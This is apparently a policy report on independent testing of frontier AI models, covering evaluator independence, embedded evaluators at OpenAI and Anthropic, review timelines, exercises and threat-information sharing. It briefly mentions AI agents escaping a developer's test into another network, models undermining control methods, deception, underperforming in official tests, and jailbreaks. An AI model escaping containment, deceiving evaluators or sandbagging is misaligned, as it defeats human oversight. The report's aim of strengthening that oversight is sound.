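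This rule would work badly in AI because there are only about five frontier developers. A tester who had examined models from all of them could not join any of them for a year, and many good candidates might refuse the testing job. It would be more sensible to restrict only the person who leads a test, and only from joining the company whose model was tested. Keeping that person on full pay for six months would cost the government about $114,000 at the top of the special scale, which is small compared with the harm a biased report could do.

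### Inspectors in nuclear plants and banks

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed resident inspectors at American nuclear plants since the late 1970s, and it expanded the programme after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Its long-standing rules require each plant to give them an office and the same immediate access as regular employees, subject to the usual security and safety checks. Plant staff may not warn their colleagues that an inspector is coming.

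The commission also tries to keep inspectors from growing too close to the plant. It has normally moved them to another site after seven years at most. Inspectors, their spouses and their young children may not own shares in the nuclear companies on the commission's list. The industry pays for much of the commission's work through fees, but a plant cannot choose its inspectors or stop paying because it dislikes a report.

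Resident inspectors can still miss a serious problem. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel on top of the reactor, leaving only a thin inner lining. The damage had developed over several years while resident inspectors worked there.

Bank regulators place examiners inside the largest American banks, where they have had trouble staying independent. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a professor at Columbia University, to find out why its supervisors had missed so much. His 2009 report described a culture in which supervisors deferred to the banks and were afraid to contradict their own superiors. One employee told him that within three weeks an examiner could become captured and start to see things as the bank did.

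Carmen Segarra joined the New York Fed in 2011, after Beim's report, and examined Goldman Sachs. She secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings before the New York Fed dismissed her in 2012. She said her superiors had pressed her to change a finding that Goldman had no proper policy on conflicts of interest. The New York Fed denied dismissing her over the finding. A court rejected her lawsuit on legal grounds without deciding who was right.

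AI evaluators are more likely to face the problems of bank examiners than those of nuclear inspectors. A nuclear inspector can point to a corroded pipe, but a bank examiner often has to argue that a policy is inadequate. AI evaluators are in a similar position because they still lack agreed measures for many of the risks they study. AI developers, like banks, can also offer the people who inspect them much better-paid jobs.

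### The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with roughly the access of an employee, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. Apollo Research makes the case for such access in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). It argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, because that behaviour arose much earlier in development. A company may also use a dangerous model internally for months before anyone outside can test it.

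Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, gives several reasons for sending independent organisations, rather than officials, into AI companies. A team of officials might be wasted if its department lost the fight over who runs AI policy. Leicht also expects a company's safety staff to stop talking freely if NSA employees join their discussions, and he objects in principle to putting officials inside private companies.

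Anthropic was the first to act. According to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), by 15 October it had started giving a team from METR employee-like access, and METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic says evaluators should not own equity in the company they examine or depend on it financially.

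Accenture is an awkward choice to evaluate Anthropic. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (Tom's Guide) reports that Anthropic pays for Accenture's evaluation work and that the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic, but a harsh report could still damage a profitable partnership. A group of evaluators published an open letter opposing such arrangements. Anthropic has discussed pilots with non-profit evaluators, which would fund the work themselves. That would remove this conflict but make the work depend on donors.

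OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* cover conflict disclosures, cooling-off periods and dispute settlement. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for success). It will set its own priorities within that run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work on site to judge how well the company's internal tests detect deception and manipulation. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, according to IT Pro.

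Apollo has published the most about its terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo staff will spend four months inside OpenAI investigating whether models try to undermine the methods used to control them. They can see relevant code, training data and unfinished versions of models. But UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report, says that access covers only agreed claims, models and periods, and that OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may talk to. OpenAI may withhold information for security reasons or to protect intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable.

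Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but concludes that these terms fall short of Altman's promise. He is right, since ordinary employees can usually approach colleagues without the company choosing which ones. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks like contract work. He cites a press report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

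Mowshowitz also quotes Apollo's terms for publishing what employees say. Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells an Apollo researcher that a model did much better in an informal trial than in the official test. Apollo may publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Even if Apollo can't publish the remark, the researcher knows what to investigate, which is an improvement on testing from outside.

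Engineers will give such hints only if they feel safe. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a reprint of a CNBC report. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe OpenAI dismissed them because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this account and says working closely with independent safety organisations remains central to its plans. Whoever is right, engineers who have heard about the dismissals may well ask a lawyer before talking to METR.

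The pilots are too short for the familiarity that develops over seven years at a nuclear plant, but evaluators who want to be invited back have a more immediate reason to be lenient. Leicht expects the risk of capture to fall once the government requires evaluations, because companies could no longer choose whether to have them. He also suggests rotating evaluators and increasing their number. Rotation would be difficult at present, because METR is already working inside both companies and Leicht considers no other organisation as close to being able to do the whole job.

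### Substitutes for the promotion rule

A government cannot control promotions inside a company, but it can make experience on both sides more valuable, most simply by paying for secondments. Congress could let CAISI borrow engineers from developers, guarantee their right to return to an equivalent job, and pay them from a fee on all frontier developers, much as nuclear plants help to fund their inspectors. Raising the pay of 20 people from $228,000 to $555,000 would cost about $6.5 million a year, more than 40% of CAISI's 2026 funding. The engineers could write tests and teach CAISI's staff how to get the best performance out of a model. They should not test their own employer's models or see a rival's secrets, which limits their usefulness. Even then, any shares they kept would give them a financial interest in the result.

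A more ambitious law could reserve certain posts for people with experience on both sides. For example, each developer might have to name the people who sign its safety reports, and those people would need to have spent at least a year with a government or third-party evaluator. With ten such posts at each of five developers, about 50 well-paid jobs would require this experience, enough for ambitious young researchers to notice. A company could make the posts ceremonial, however, so the law would also have to give their holders access to all test results and the right to report concerns to the government. The military's experience suggests that any waivers of the one-year requirement should be published.

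Congress could also copy the promotion targets by making companies report whether staff who help evaluators are promoted as often as their colleagues. This is the least promising idea because the groups would be tiny. If two of twelve engineers were promoted in a year, the rate would be 17 per cent, and one more promotion would raise it to 25. A company could also improve its figures by assigning only engineers it already expected to promote, or by counting very few people as helpers, as the services did with joint specialists. Protecting individual engineers from retaliation would do more good.

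Secondments are the best place to start, because almost nobody would qualify for the reserved posts today. The 1986 Act handled the same problem by letting the secretary of defense waive the joint tour until 1992 for officers with significant joint experience from other assignments. An AI law could similarly count past work at CAISI, UK AISI or METR, and phase in the requirement as the first engineers return from secondment.

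## Lead times, training and exercises

The agencies and companies named in a testing law will not be ready to carry it out on the day Congress passes it. They need time to write rules and hire staff. The staff then have to learn how the other organisations work and practise with them before a real emergency. Legislators often set only a start date and leave the rest to the agencies, but the Goldwater-Nichols Act also covered training.

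### What was ready when the duties began

| Date | What took effect | What was ready | What was not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January 1992 | End of a temporary exemption from the joint-posting rule for American officers | The promotion rules and a list of qualifying posts | Enough officers who had held such a post |
| 2 August 2025 | EU duties on providers of general-purpose models | A code of practice, 23 days old | Fines, and many of the tests |
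| 1 August 2026 | Deadline for the American voluntary framework | The framework and its classified tests | A published text, and settled roles for NIST and CISA |
| 2 August 2026 | The European Commission's enforcement powers | Legal powers, and a year's experience with the code | Full compliance for older models, which have until August 2027 |

The U.S. *Goldwater-Nichols Department of Defense Reorganization Act of 1986* staggered its deadlines. The new minimum length for joint postings took effect after 90 days and the new rules for promotion boards after 120. The secretary of defense had six months to list the qualifying posts, eight months to write career guidelines, and two years to fill about half of the posts above the rank of captain with joint specialists. During those two years, the first specialists could skip either the joint school or part of the experience requirement, but not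 both.

The rules were written in months, but it took more than 12 years to supply enough qualified officers. The five-year temporary exemption for officers who were already senior ended in 1992. That was too soon, even though an officer who started a joint posting of three and a half years in January 1987 would have finished it in mid-1990. In November 1993 Congress told the secretary to certify that each service had a plan for producing enough qualified officers by 1 January 1999, according to the U.S. Code (2011).

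The EU AI Act came into force in August 2024 and gave providers of general-purpose models a year to prepare. The code of practice was due in May 2025 but did not appear until 10 July. Guidelines on which companies the duties covered followed eight days later. That summer the Commission's AI Office was still inviting bids for about €9 million of outside help with testing. The Commission could not fine anyone until August 2026, a year after the duties began, which made the late code tolerable. The extra year also gave the AI Office more time to find skilled testers, without whom a power to demand access to models is of little use.

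Executive Order 14409 allowed only 60 days for the American framework. Agencies moved fastest where they already had the authority and probably a draft. CISA issued a binding directive on fixing software flaws in civilian agencies on 10 June, eight days after the order, according to Biometric Update's *Trump's frontier AI plan leaves public safeguards unanswered*. The framework took the full 60 days. Even its thresholds are classified, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026).

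Government and company staff were due to meet about it on 4 August. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, so a full 30-day review would have had to start on the day of that meeting. According to CBS News, Sam Altman said OpenAI had submitted Astra and found the process "productive". Neither the company nor the government has to disclose how long the review lasted or what it found.

The agencies might have had to rush less if the government had kept the reporting duty that Biden created in 2023. A long lead time does little good if the next president discards the preparation. Senator Mark Warner welcomed Trump's order but complained that the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled" (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting*).

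### A staff college for AI testing

American officers learn to work with other services through *joint professional military education*. They start at their own service's staff college, and some later attend a joint school such as the Joint Forces Staff College in Norfolk, Virginia, whose main course lasts about ten weeks. In seminars, officers from different services plan an imaginary campaign together. A naval officer learns how long the Army needs to move a division and meets some of the people to call about it later.

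The 1986 Act required the schools to revise their courses for classes starting after July 1987, and newly selected generals and admirals to take a course on working with the other services. Every joint specialist who graduated from a joint school had to go straight to a joint post, unless the secretary made an exception. More than half of the other graduates had to do the same. Without this rule, a service could have sent officers to a joint school and then taken them back before they used what they had learned.

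AI testing has no equivalent school. CAISI's testers would need to learn how a developer prepares a model for release, who at the company can change a safeguard, and how intelligence analysts express doubt in their reports. Company engineers would need to know how to handle secret information, what testers look for in a log, and where a finding goes after they hand it over.

Intelligence officers may have the most to learn, because a test score looks more precise than it is. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of control over AI, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to ensure that results mean much outside the test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, adds that results vary for more reasons when testers evaluate a group of agents rather than a single model.

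A lesson based on the simulated attack on a power company would teach an engineer and an intelligence officer more than a lecture on uncertainty. The class would first get the model to complete three tasks, and the engineer would show how to raise the score to six. The officer would then write a one-page warning for a cabinet secretary explaining both numbers, and the engineer would check whether it was accurate.

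Some of the course would have to be classified, which would delay its start by months. Khan notes that the clearances and data-sharing arrangements needed to use intelligence in model testing do not exist in usable form, and thinks the intelligence may be much harder to share than to collect. People who need clearances should therefore apply when Congress passes a law, rather than when testing is about to start.

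Developers are unlikely to spare good engineers for a ten-week course. Two weeks of teaching followed by work on a real test would be more realistic. The teachers would have to rewrite the course every few months because test methods change much faster than military doctrine. The National Defense University could host it, since it already teaches classified subjects to people from several agencies.

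### The CISA exercises

The closest thing to a rehearsal so far came from the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, which CISA set up in 2021 so that companies and agencies could plan against cyber threats together. In June 2024, it held a four-hour tabletop exercise, in which people talk through an imaginary emergency without touching real systems. More than 50 specialists, including some from OpenAI, Microsoft and Nvidia, met at a Microsoft building in Reston, Virginia, and worked out how they would share information and respond to a security incident involving an AI-enabled system. A second exercise, at Scale AI in San Francisco that September, dealt with a hypothetical incident in the financial sector.

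The main public result was a playbook published in January 2025. CISA says it explains how companies can share information about incidents and weaknesses, how the law protects what they share, and what the agency does with it. These topics suggest that participants had been unsure about them. People who don't know whether a report could be used against their company, or whether anyone will read it, will probably send it late or not at all.

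Seven months from the first exercise to a usable document is respectable. But the playbook is a set of procedures, and other companies would also benefit from knowing what went wrong during the exercises. The North American electricity industry has held the GridEx exercise every two years since 2011 and publishes the lessons.

A four-hour discussion can show whether people know whom to call, but not whether they could get through. The units that met at Desert One in 1980 had planned for months and still arrived with incompatible radios. As CISA described them, neither scenario involved a developer's own agents escaping from a test, as OpenAI's did in July 2026.

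A useful next exercise could start on a Friday evening, with AI agents leaving a developer's test and entering another company's network. The organisers would use real staff and an isolated copy of the systems. They would measure how long it takes to stop the agents and how soon the other company is told, and check whether anyone at the developer is cleared to read the NSA's reply. They would also need to promise that mistakes made in the exercise could not lead to penalties, and Anthropic, for one, has reason to want that promise in writing.

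CISA also needs staff to run the exercises. Senate appropriators proposed about $2.68 billion for the agency on 12 November, along with protections for its staffing, according to MeriTalk. Two exercises a year would cost a tiny fraction of that sum. The exercises need to be regular because the people who attended in 2024 will have changed jobs by the time a crisis comes.

### Thirty days or ninety

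Trained testers still need enough time with each model. The draft order of May 2026 gave the government up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The signed order allows up to 30 days. O'Brien reports that this was shorter than some in the industry had expected, but that a longer period might have seemed too burdensome in such a competitive business.

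Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute told NPR that good testing is a cycle of tests, fixes and more tests before the decision to release. Fourteen days might allow one round, and thirty might allow two if the developer makes its repairs within a week. UK AISI's work on OpenAI's biological safeguards ran from May into August 2025, which is closer to 90 days. CAISI at first misjudged the flaws it found in ChatGPT Agent.

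However, 90 days is a long time compared with how quickly models change. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026, so a 90-day review would have had to begin on 3 June, nine days before the government restricted its predecessor, Fable 5. Few developers could hand over a finished model that early. They would keep changing it during the review, and the testers' report would describe a version that the developer was not going to sell.

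A longer review also gives officials more time to hold up a company they dislike. According to O'Brien, Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, already worries that the NSA director could target companies such as Anthropic when deciding which models to examine.

Thirty days seems about right for a cyber test that the agencies have prepared in advance, especially since the period ends before even the trusted partners get the model. It is probably too short for questions that lack an agreed method, such as whether a model would try to escape its developer's control. Testers would do better to study those questions while the model is being trained, as the embedded evaluators have begun to do, than to leave them to the last month.

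### The September 2026 queue

Suppose developers release 24 covered models a year and each review takes 30 days. That makes 720 review-days a year, so about two reviews would be in progress on an average day. With 14-day reviews the average would be about one, and with 90-day reviews about six.

But developers do not space their releases evenly. They released or announced six well-known models in September 2026. In the table, each 30-day review ends the day before the model's actual release or announcement. The last two columns are for a hypothetical office with two teams that reviews models in order of arrival and always takes the full 30 days for each.

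| Model | Date | Ideal review | Review by one of two teams | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 1 September | 2–31 August | 2–31 August | None |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) | 2 September | 3 August–1 September | 3 August–1 September | None |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 3 September | 4 August–2 September | 1–30 September | 28 days |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 21 September | 22 August–20 September | 2 September–1 October | 11 days |
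| Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 22 September | 23 August–21 September | 1–30 October | 39 days |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 30 September | 31 August–29 September | 2–31 October | 32 days |

All six ideal reviews overlap on 31 August. An office sized for the average of two reviews at a time would have been overloaded every day from 4 August to 20 September. If the law had let developers release on time anyway, Astra's developer would have released it after two days of testing.

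The real queue may be shorter. The public doesn't know which of these models would count as covered, and some may not be good enough at hacking to reach the threshold. Two come from Anthropic, so testers could reuse some of their preparation. But a company may give a model to trusted partners weeks before announcing it, which would move the review earlier, perhaps into another crowded month.

If each review needed eight testers, two reviews at once would need 16 people and six would need 48. Hiring 48 would be wasteful if they only reviewed models, although they could write new tests in quiet months. A reserve would be cheaper. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess models independently. These centres have secure buildings and existing defence contracts,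 and they do not depend on developers for money. The Federation concedes that an extra assessor takes time. This is less of a problem if the centres join only when the queue is long and their staff have already taken the same course and exercises as the regular testers.

### Fixed dates, capability triggers and pilots

Testers get better with more time to prepare, but models keep advancing in the meantime. When the EU's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, ChatGPT Agent had been out for only a few weeks. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that Mythos found thousands of software flaws, which happened before the Commission could fine anyone. A test designed at the start of that year might have been far too easy by the end.

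A fixed date at least lets everyone plan. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill about shutting down dangerous systems, would require rules within 90 days of enactment, according to Broadband Breakfast. Whether 90 days is enough depends on what the rules must contain. Khan thinks a duty to publish safety reports could start soonest, because companies, California and the EU already have templates, but that agreed tests for severe risks will take years. Congress could set an early date for the reports and a later one for the tests. But a fixed date can come before anyone is ready, as in 1992, or too late to prevent the danger it was meant to address.

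A *capability trigger* starts a duty when a model reaches a certain level of skill. The June order uses one, which has the advantage of exempting weaker models. A trigger works badly if the level is secret, partly because a company can't set aside a month for a review if it has no idea whether its next model will need one. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, accepts that publishing the tests would show adversaries which attacks the government can detect, but objects that even some of a model's own developers may not learn the result if they lack clearances, and that Congress gets no unclassified summary.

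A trigger also gives no lead time, and publication would not fix this, because the testers must be ready on the day a model reaches it. A lower trigger for preparation would help. In the power-company test, the agencies could be required to clear staff and book the reserve when a model first completes three tasks, and compulsory reviews could start at six. The lower trigger would still give no lead time if a single release raised the top score from two tasks to seven.

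Pilot schemes can start before a law is passed. The review of Astra was in effect a pilot, as are the evaluators' stays inside OpenAI and Anthropic. The government could also run the full 30-day procedure on a model that is already on sale, so that no release date is at stake. It should then publish how many days and people the review took and what information arrived late, none of which needs to be secret. Pilots tend to make the procedure look better than it is, because the companies that volunteer are the most willing to help. An agency that dislikes a duty can also delay it by piloting it for years.

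It would make sense to use all of these methods for different jobs. Congress could order pilots immediately and set a deadline, perhaps a year later, for companies to publish their reports and agencies to have trained testers. A trigger would decide only which models need a review. If the pilots showed that a decent review takes 45 days, Congress could change the law before the deadline. A year allows time for several courses, two exercises and a few pilot reviews, but few people would have long experience on both sides by then, so the first compulsory reviews would still depend on a small number of veterans from the voluntary ones.

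## Sharing information about threats

A model is tested once before release, but attackers keep changing their methods for as long as it is in use. One developer may notice a new trick in its logs a month before its competitors encounter it, and the NSA may have seen the same group at work two months before that. Banks, hospitals and power companies have had this problem for decades and deal with it mainly through *information sharing and analysis centers* (ISACs), in which companies from one industry exchange warnings with each other and with the government. President Clinton called for such centers in 1998, and the banks founded theirs a year later.

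### How a warning travels

In a hypothetical case, a bank discovers that an employee has opened a fake invoice and that the file is sending data to an unknown web address. The bank's security team blocks the address and writes a report for its Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC). The report includes the web address, a digital fingerprint of the file and a few lines on how the attack worked. It leaves out the employee's name, the customers' details and anything about the bank's network that others don't need.

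The team then labels the report to show who may see it, usually with the Traffic Light Protocol. Red limits the information to the individuals who receive it directly. Amber lets them pass it on within their own organisation and to clients who need it, green lets it circulate in the wider security community, and clear lets anyone publish it. The bank chooses amber, because the attackers would switch to a new address if they saw the old one published.

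The ISAC's analysts find that two other members have reported the same file, and send out a warning that doesn't name the bank. Members add the address to their filters and search their logs for it. One finds that data has been leaving its network for three weeks and reports what the attackers were looking for. The first bank learns this too, which is the main benefit it gets from reporting.

CISA runs an automated version of this exchange, called Automated Indicator Sharing. Participants sign an agreement and connect a server to send and receive *indicators*, which are technical signs of an attack, such as a malicious website. Most indicators come from government agencies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026).

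Threats to AI models are harder to share in this form. A malicious web address is the same for every bank, but a jailbreak may work on one company's model and fail on another's until someone rewords it. The developer therefore has to share the idea behind the jailbreak, which would also help anyone who wanted to use it. A careless recipient can do more damage with that idea than with a web address, so developers need to trust each other more than banks do.

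### What members fear and what the law protects

A company that reports an attack takes a risk that mostly benefits others. The 2015 Information Sharing Act reduces that risk in several ways, which the law firm Perkins Coie lists in *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025).

| What a member fears | What the Act does | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A customer or shareholder sues over the report | Bars claims over sharing and monitoring that follow its rules | Claims over the weak security that let the attackers in |
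| A journalist or competitor asks the government for its copy | Exempts the report from federal and state public-records laws | Leaks |
| A regulator uses the report to punish the company | Limits regulatory use of shared information | Agencies may still draw on it when they write security rules |
| A rival profits from the report | Preserves legal privilege and trade-secret protection | The rival still knows about the weakness |

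The Act also exempts the sharing of threat information from antitrust law. To qualify, companies must remove personal information and share for a cybersecurity purpose. The Act does not require anyone to share information or act on what they receive, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). It reduces the legal risk of sharing but does not give companies a reason to share.

Lawyers disagree about how far the protection from liability goes. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* says it covers the use of defensive measures, such as software fixes. WilmerHale's *Critical National Security Law, CISA 2015, Set to Expire* (2025) says the Act permits such measures but does not protect companies from liability for operating them. WilmerHale is probably right, because the Act's liability section mentions only monitoring and sharing. The difference matters, for example, to a power company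 that installs a fix from someone else and then loses electricity for a day.

The Act never mentions AI. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat intelligence, thinks its definitions could cover much of what AI companies need. But he would add new ones, such as one for attempts to copy a model through its outputs, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). A jailbreak is arguably a way of defeating a security control, which the Act already covers. Other important findings would be hard to fit into any definition of a cyber threat. For example, a developer's discovery that its model can guide someone through making a pathogen is not about computer security, so a company that told its rivals could not rely on the Act.

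### A law that keeps expiring

Congress originally passed the Act for ten years. It lapsed on 1 October 2025, when the government shut down, and Congress revived it on 12 November. It lapsed again at the end of January 2026. On 3 February, Trump signed an extension to 30 September that also covered the earlier gap, according to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (Brown, 2026). A temporary budget law then extended the Act to 11 December. By early December, Congress had not agreed on another budget law to extend it again, according to *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline* (International Business Times UK).

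Hardly anyone in Congress opposes the Act itself. Rand Paul, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has blocked a long renewal because he first wants a ban on officials pressing social media companies to remove posts. His complaint is about the past conduct of the agency CISA, which shares its initials with the Act. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, accuses him of conflating the two.

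The House version of the annual defence bill would extend the Act to 2035, but the Senate version would not. Starks (2026) reports in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* that thirty-five business groups asked for the House version on 1 November. Paul will no longer chair his committee when the Democrats take over the Senate in January. Peters is retiring, but the next most senior Democrat on the committee, Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire, co-sponsored his bill for a ten-year extension. A long renewal therefore looks more likely in 2027 than it has for two years.

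### The end of a protected forum

The Act protects the information that companies pass on, but officials and companies also need to talk about it. A power company might want to tell CISA which substations would cause the widest blackout if they failed, and neither side would want to discuss that in public. But a 1972 law generally requires groups that advise the federal government to announce their meetings, open them to the public and keep records that anyone can request.

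From 2006, the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council exempted companies and officials from these rules, but the Department of Homeland Security abolished the council in March 2025. Companies could still send CISA threat indicators, but joint planning became legally riskier, particularly when several companies wanted to advise the government as a group.

The council's successor, ANCHOR-CI, is meant to restore a closed forum and widen it. In February 2026, while CISA was still developing ANCHOR-CI, Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, told reporters that the old council's charter had never explicitly covered cybersecurity. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the new framework would allow working groups on single topics, such as undersea cables, and would include operators who had no clear place in the old one. AI developers also had no obvious place in the old framework, because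 the government has never made AI a critical infrastructure sector. A working group on frontier models would let them take part without that designation.

### Does protected but voluntary sharing work?

The most discouraging evidence is the decline of CISA's automated exchange. In September 2024 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security reported that participation had fallen to its lowest level since 2017. Between 2020 and 2022 the number of participants dropped by more than half, and the number of indicators they shared fell by 93 per cent. The inspector general attributed the decline partly to the loss of a major contributor, and criticised CISA for having no strategy to recruit and keep others.

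The Act's protections were fully in force throughout those years, so legal uncertainty can't explain why companies left or contributed little. The figures may exaggerate the loss, however, because one good warning can be worth more than a million old web addresses. Some companies may also have moved to their ISAC or a commercial service that gave them more information. But if CISA's exchange had been useful, its members would have had less reason to look elsewhere.

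The lapses of 2025 and 2026 suggest the same thing. Daniel told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing, and Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* also describes the effect of the first lapse as limited. Companies that had worked together for years apparently trusted each other enough to continue. But Daniel suspects that the uncertainty discouraged organisations that had not yet started sharing or were considering sharing more. This is a problem for AI, because most of the companies involved are new to this kind of sharing.

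In one success, companies worked with the FBI to contain Chinese state hackers known as Salt Typhoon, who had broken into American telephone networks, and to warn 80 other countries. Brown credits the Act with strengthening the response. It may have, but the companies and the FBI would have worked together on an attack this large under almost any law. Legal protection matters more outside such crises, when a company finds something unusual and could easily not report it.

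The privacy fears that dominated the debate in 2015 have not come true so far. Recent reviews by inspectors general found no case in which someone shared personal information in violation of the Act, according to the Congressional Research Service.

### Why companies share less than would be useful

Economists explained much of this before the Act existed. In 2003 Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn published a model of companies that spend money on computer security and can share what they learn. In their model, sharing lets each company reach the same level of protection at lower cost. But each company would do better by using the others' discoveries and withholding its own, so without an incentive to share, the companies stop sharing.

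In a simplified example, companies A and B each want protection worth $100,000. If one shares its findings, every dollar it spends on security also gives the other 50 cents' worth of protection.

| Who shares | A spends | B spends |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Both | About $67,000 | About $67,000 |
| Only B | $50,000 | $100,000 |

If both share, each buys about $67,000 of protection and gets the remaining $33,000 from the other. If A stops sharing, B has to pay for all of its own protection. B then has more findings to pass on, so A receives $50,000 of protection free and cuts its own spending by another $17,000. B gains nothing from continuing to share, so it will stop too if sharing takes even an hour of a lawyer's time. Each company will then spend $100,000 again.

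The example assumes that both companies want the same protection whatever it costs them. In the economists' full model, each company still spends less when it receives information from others, but total protection can rise or fall. The model leaves out competition for customers.

Esther Gal-Or and Anindya Ghose added competition in 2005, modelling two companies that sell similar products and set their own prices. In their model, better security attracts customers, while a leak of shared information can drive them away. Gal-Or and Ghose found that fiercer rivals, whose products were closer substitutes, gained more from sharing. This was partly because better security raised demand for both products and made the companies less inclined to undercut each other. Sharing and spending on security also reinforced each other, whereas in the 2003 model shared information replaced some of the spending.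 The difference probably arises because security in the later model brings in sales as well as preventing losses.

Frontier models are close substitutes for many purposes, so Gal-Or and Ghose's result suggests that AI developers have a lot to gain from sharing. But two of its assumptions fit AI badly. Developers compete at least as much on what their models can do as on how secure they are, and some security knowledge also improves the product. For example, a better way of telling a nurse's question about poisons from a murderer's reduces both misuse and annoying refusals. A developer that shared it would give up a commercial advantage, which a bank doesn't do when it shares a web address.

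Both models also leave out harm to outsiders. If a criminal uses one company's AI model to attack a hospital, the hospital suffers most of the harm. A second developer that knew about the criminal's method but didn't share it may lose nothing. Developers would therefore share too little even if none of them tried to exploit the others.

The reciprocity rule that Kolt and colleagues propose would help with free-riding. In the example, if A withheld its findings, it would receive nothing and have to spend $100,000, so sharing would save it $33,000. But B can't see what A has chosen not to report, so A could meet the rule by sharing trivial findings and withholding the valuable ones.

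As the Congressional Research Service mentions, Congress could also make sharing compulsory, perhaps for cloud providers and cybersecurity firms, which see attacks on many customers. Companies could then no longer simply refuse to share, but one afraid of a penalty might send every suspicious web address it saw and leave CISA to find the few that mattered. Requiring reports after a serious incident is easier to justify, because someone can usually confirm later that the incident happened.

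### Arrangements between AI developers

The Frontier Model Forum is the nearest thing AI developers have to an ISAC. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all six had signed an agreement to share three kinds of information: weaknesses that could let someone defeat a model's safeguards, attempts to break into or manipulate models, and model abilities that could cause large-scale harm. The third kind goes beyond what an ordinary ISAC handles, because it concerns dangers from the members' own products rather than attacks on them.

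With only six members, companies that meet regularly can get to know each other's experts and will eventually notice if one never contributes. But neither xAI nor any Chinese developer, including DeepSeek, belonged when the Forum announced the agreement. The operators of power grids and hospitals are not members either, so a warning about an attack on them is useful only if someone passes it on outside the group. No government agency is a party to the agreement. Because the exchanges are confidential, outsiders can hardly judge whether members share their most important findings or only those they lose nothing by sharing.

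### The planned AI-ISAC

Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for the Department of Homeland Security, CAISI and the Office of the National Cyber Director to set up an ISAC for AI. It would be the first ISAC to cover a technology instead of an industry. Developers could use it to share information about threats with each other and the government, which could then warn businesses about an AI-driven attack or a flaw in a widely used model.

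In February 2026 the plan was still a draft memo circulating among agencies. Andersen had no launch date and said the aim was to find the right balance between government and industry leadership, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. He did not want to duplicate what companies already had, or to build something so unsatisfactory that they would set up a rival group. These concerns are sensible, but AI models kept advancing in the meantime, and Mythos arrived about two months after his remarks.

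Some people in the industry doubt that a new centre is necessary. The technology companies' ISAC argues in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* that AI is only one of many tools attackers use, and that nobody has founded an ISAC for phishing. Existing centres already discuss AI threats and pass warnings to each other through a national council. They also know their members, so the hospitals' ISAC, for example, can explain how a new attack would affect a hospital. The technology ISAC has an interest in opposing a new centre, which might compete with it for members and attention.

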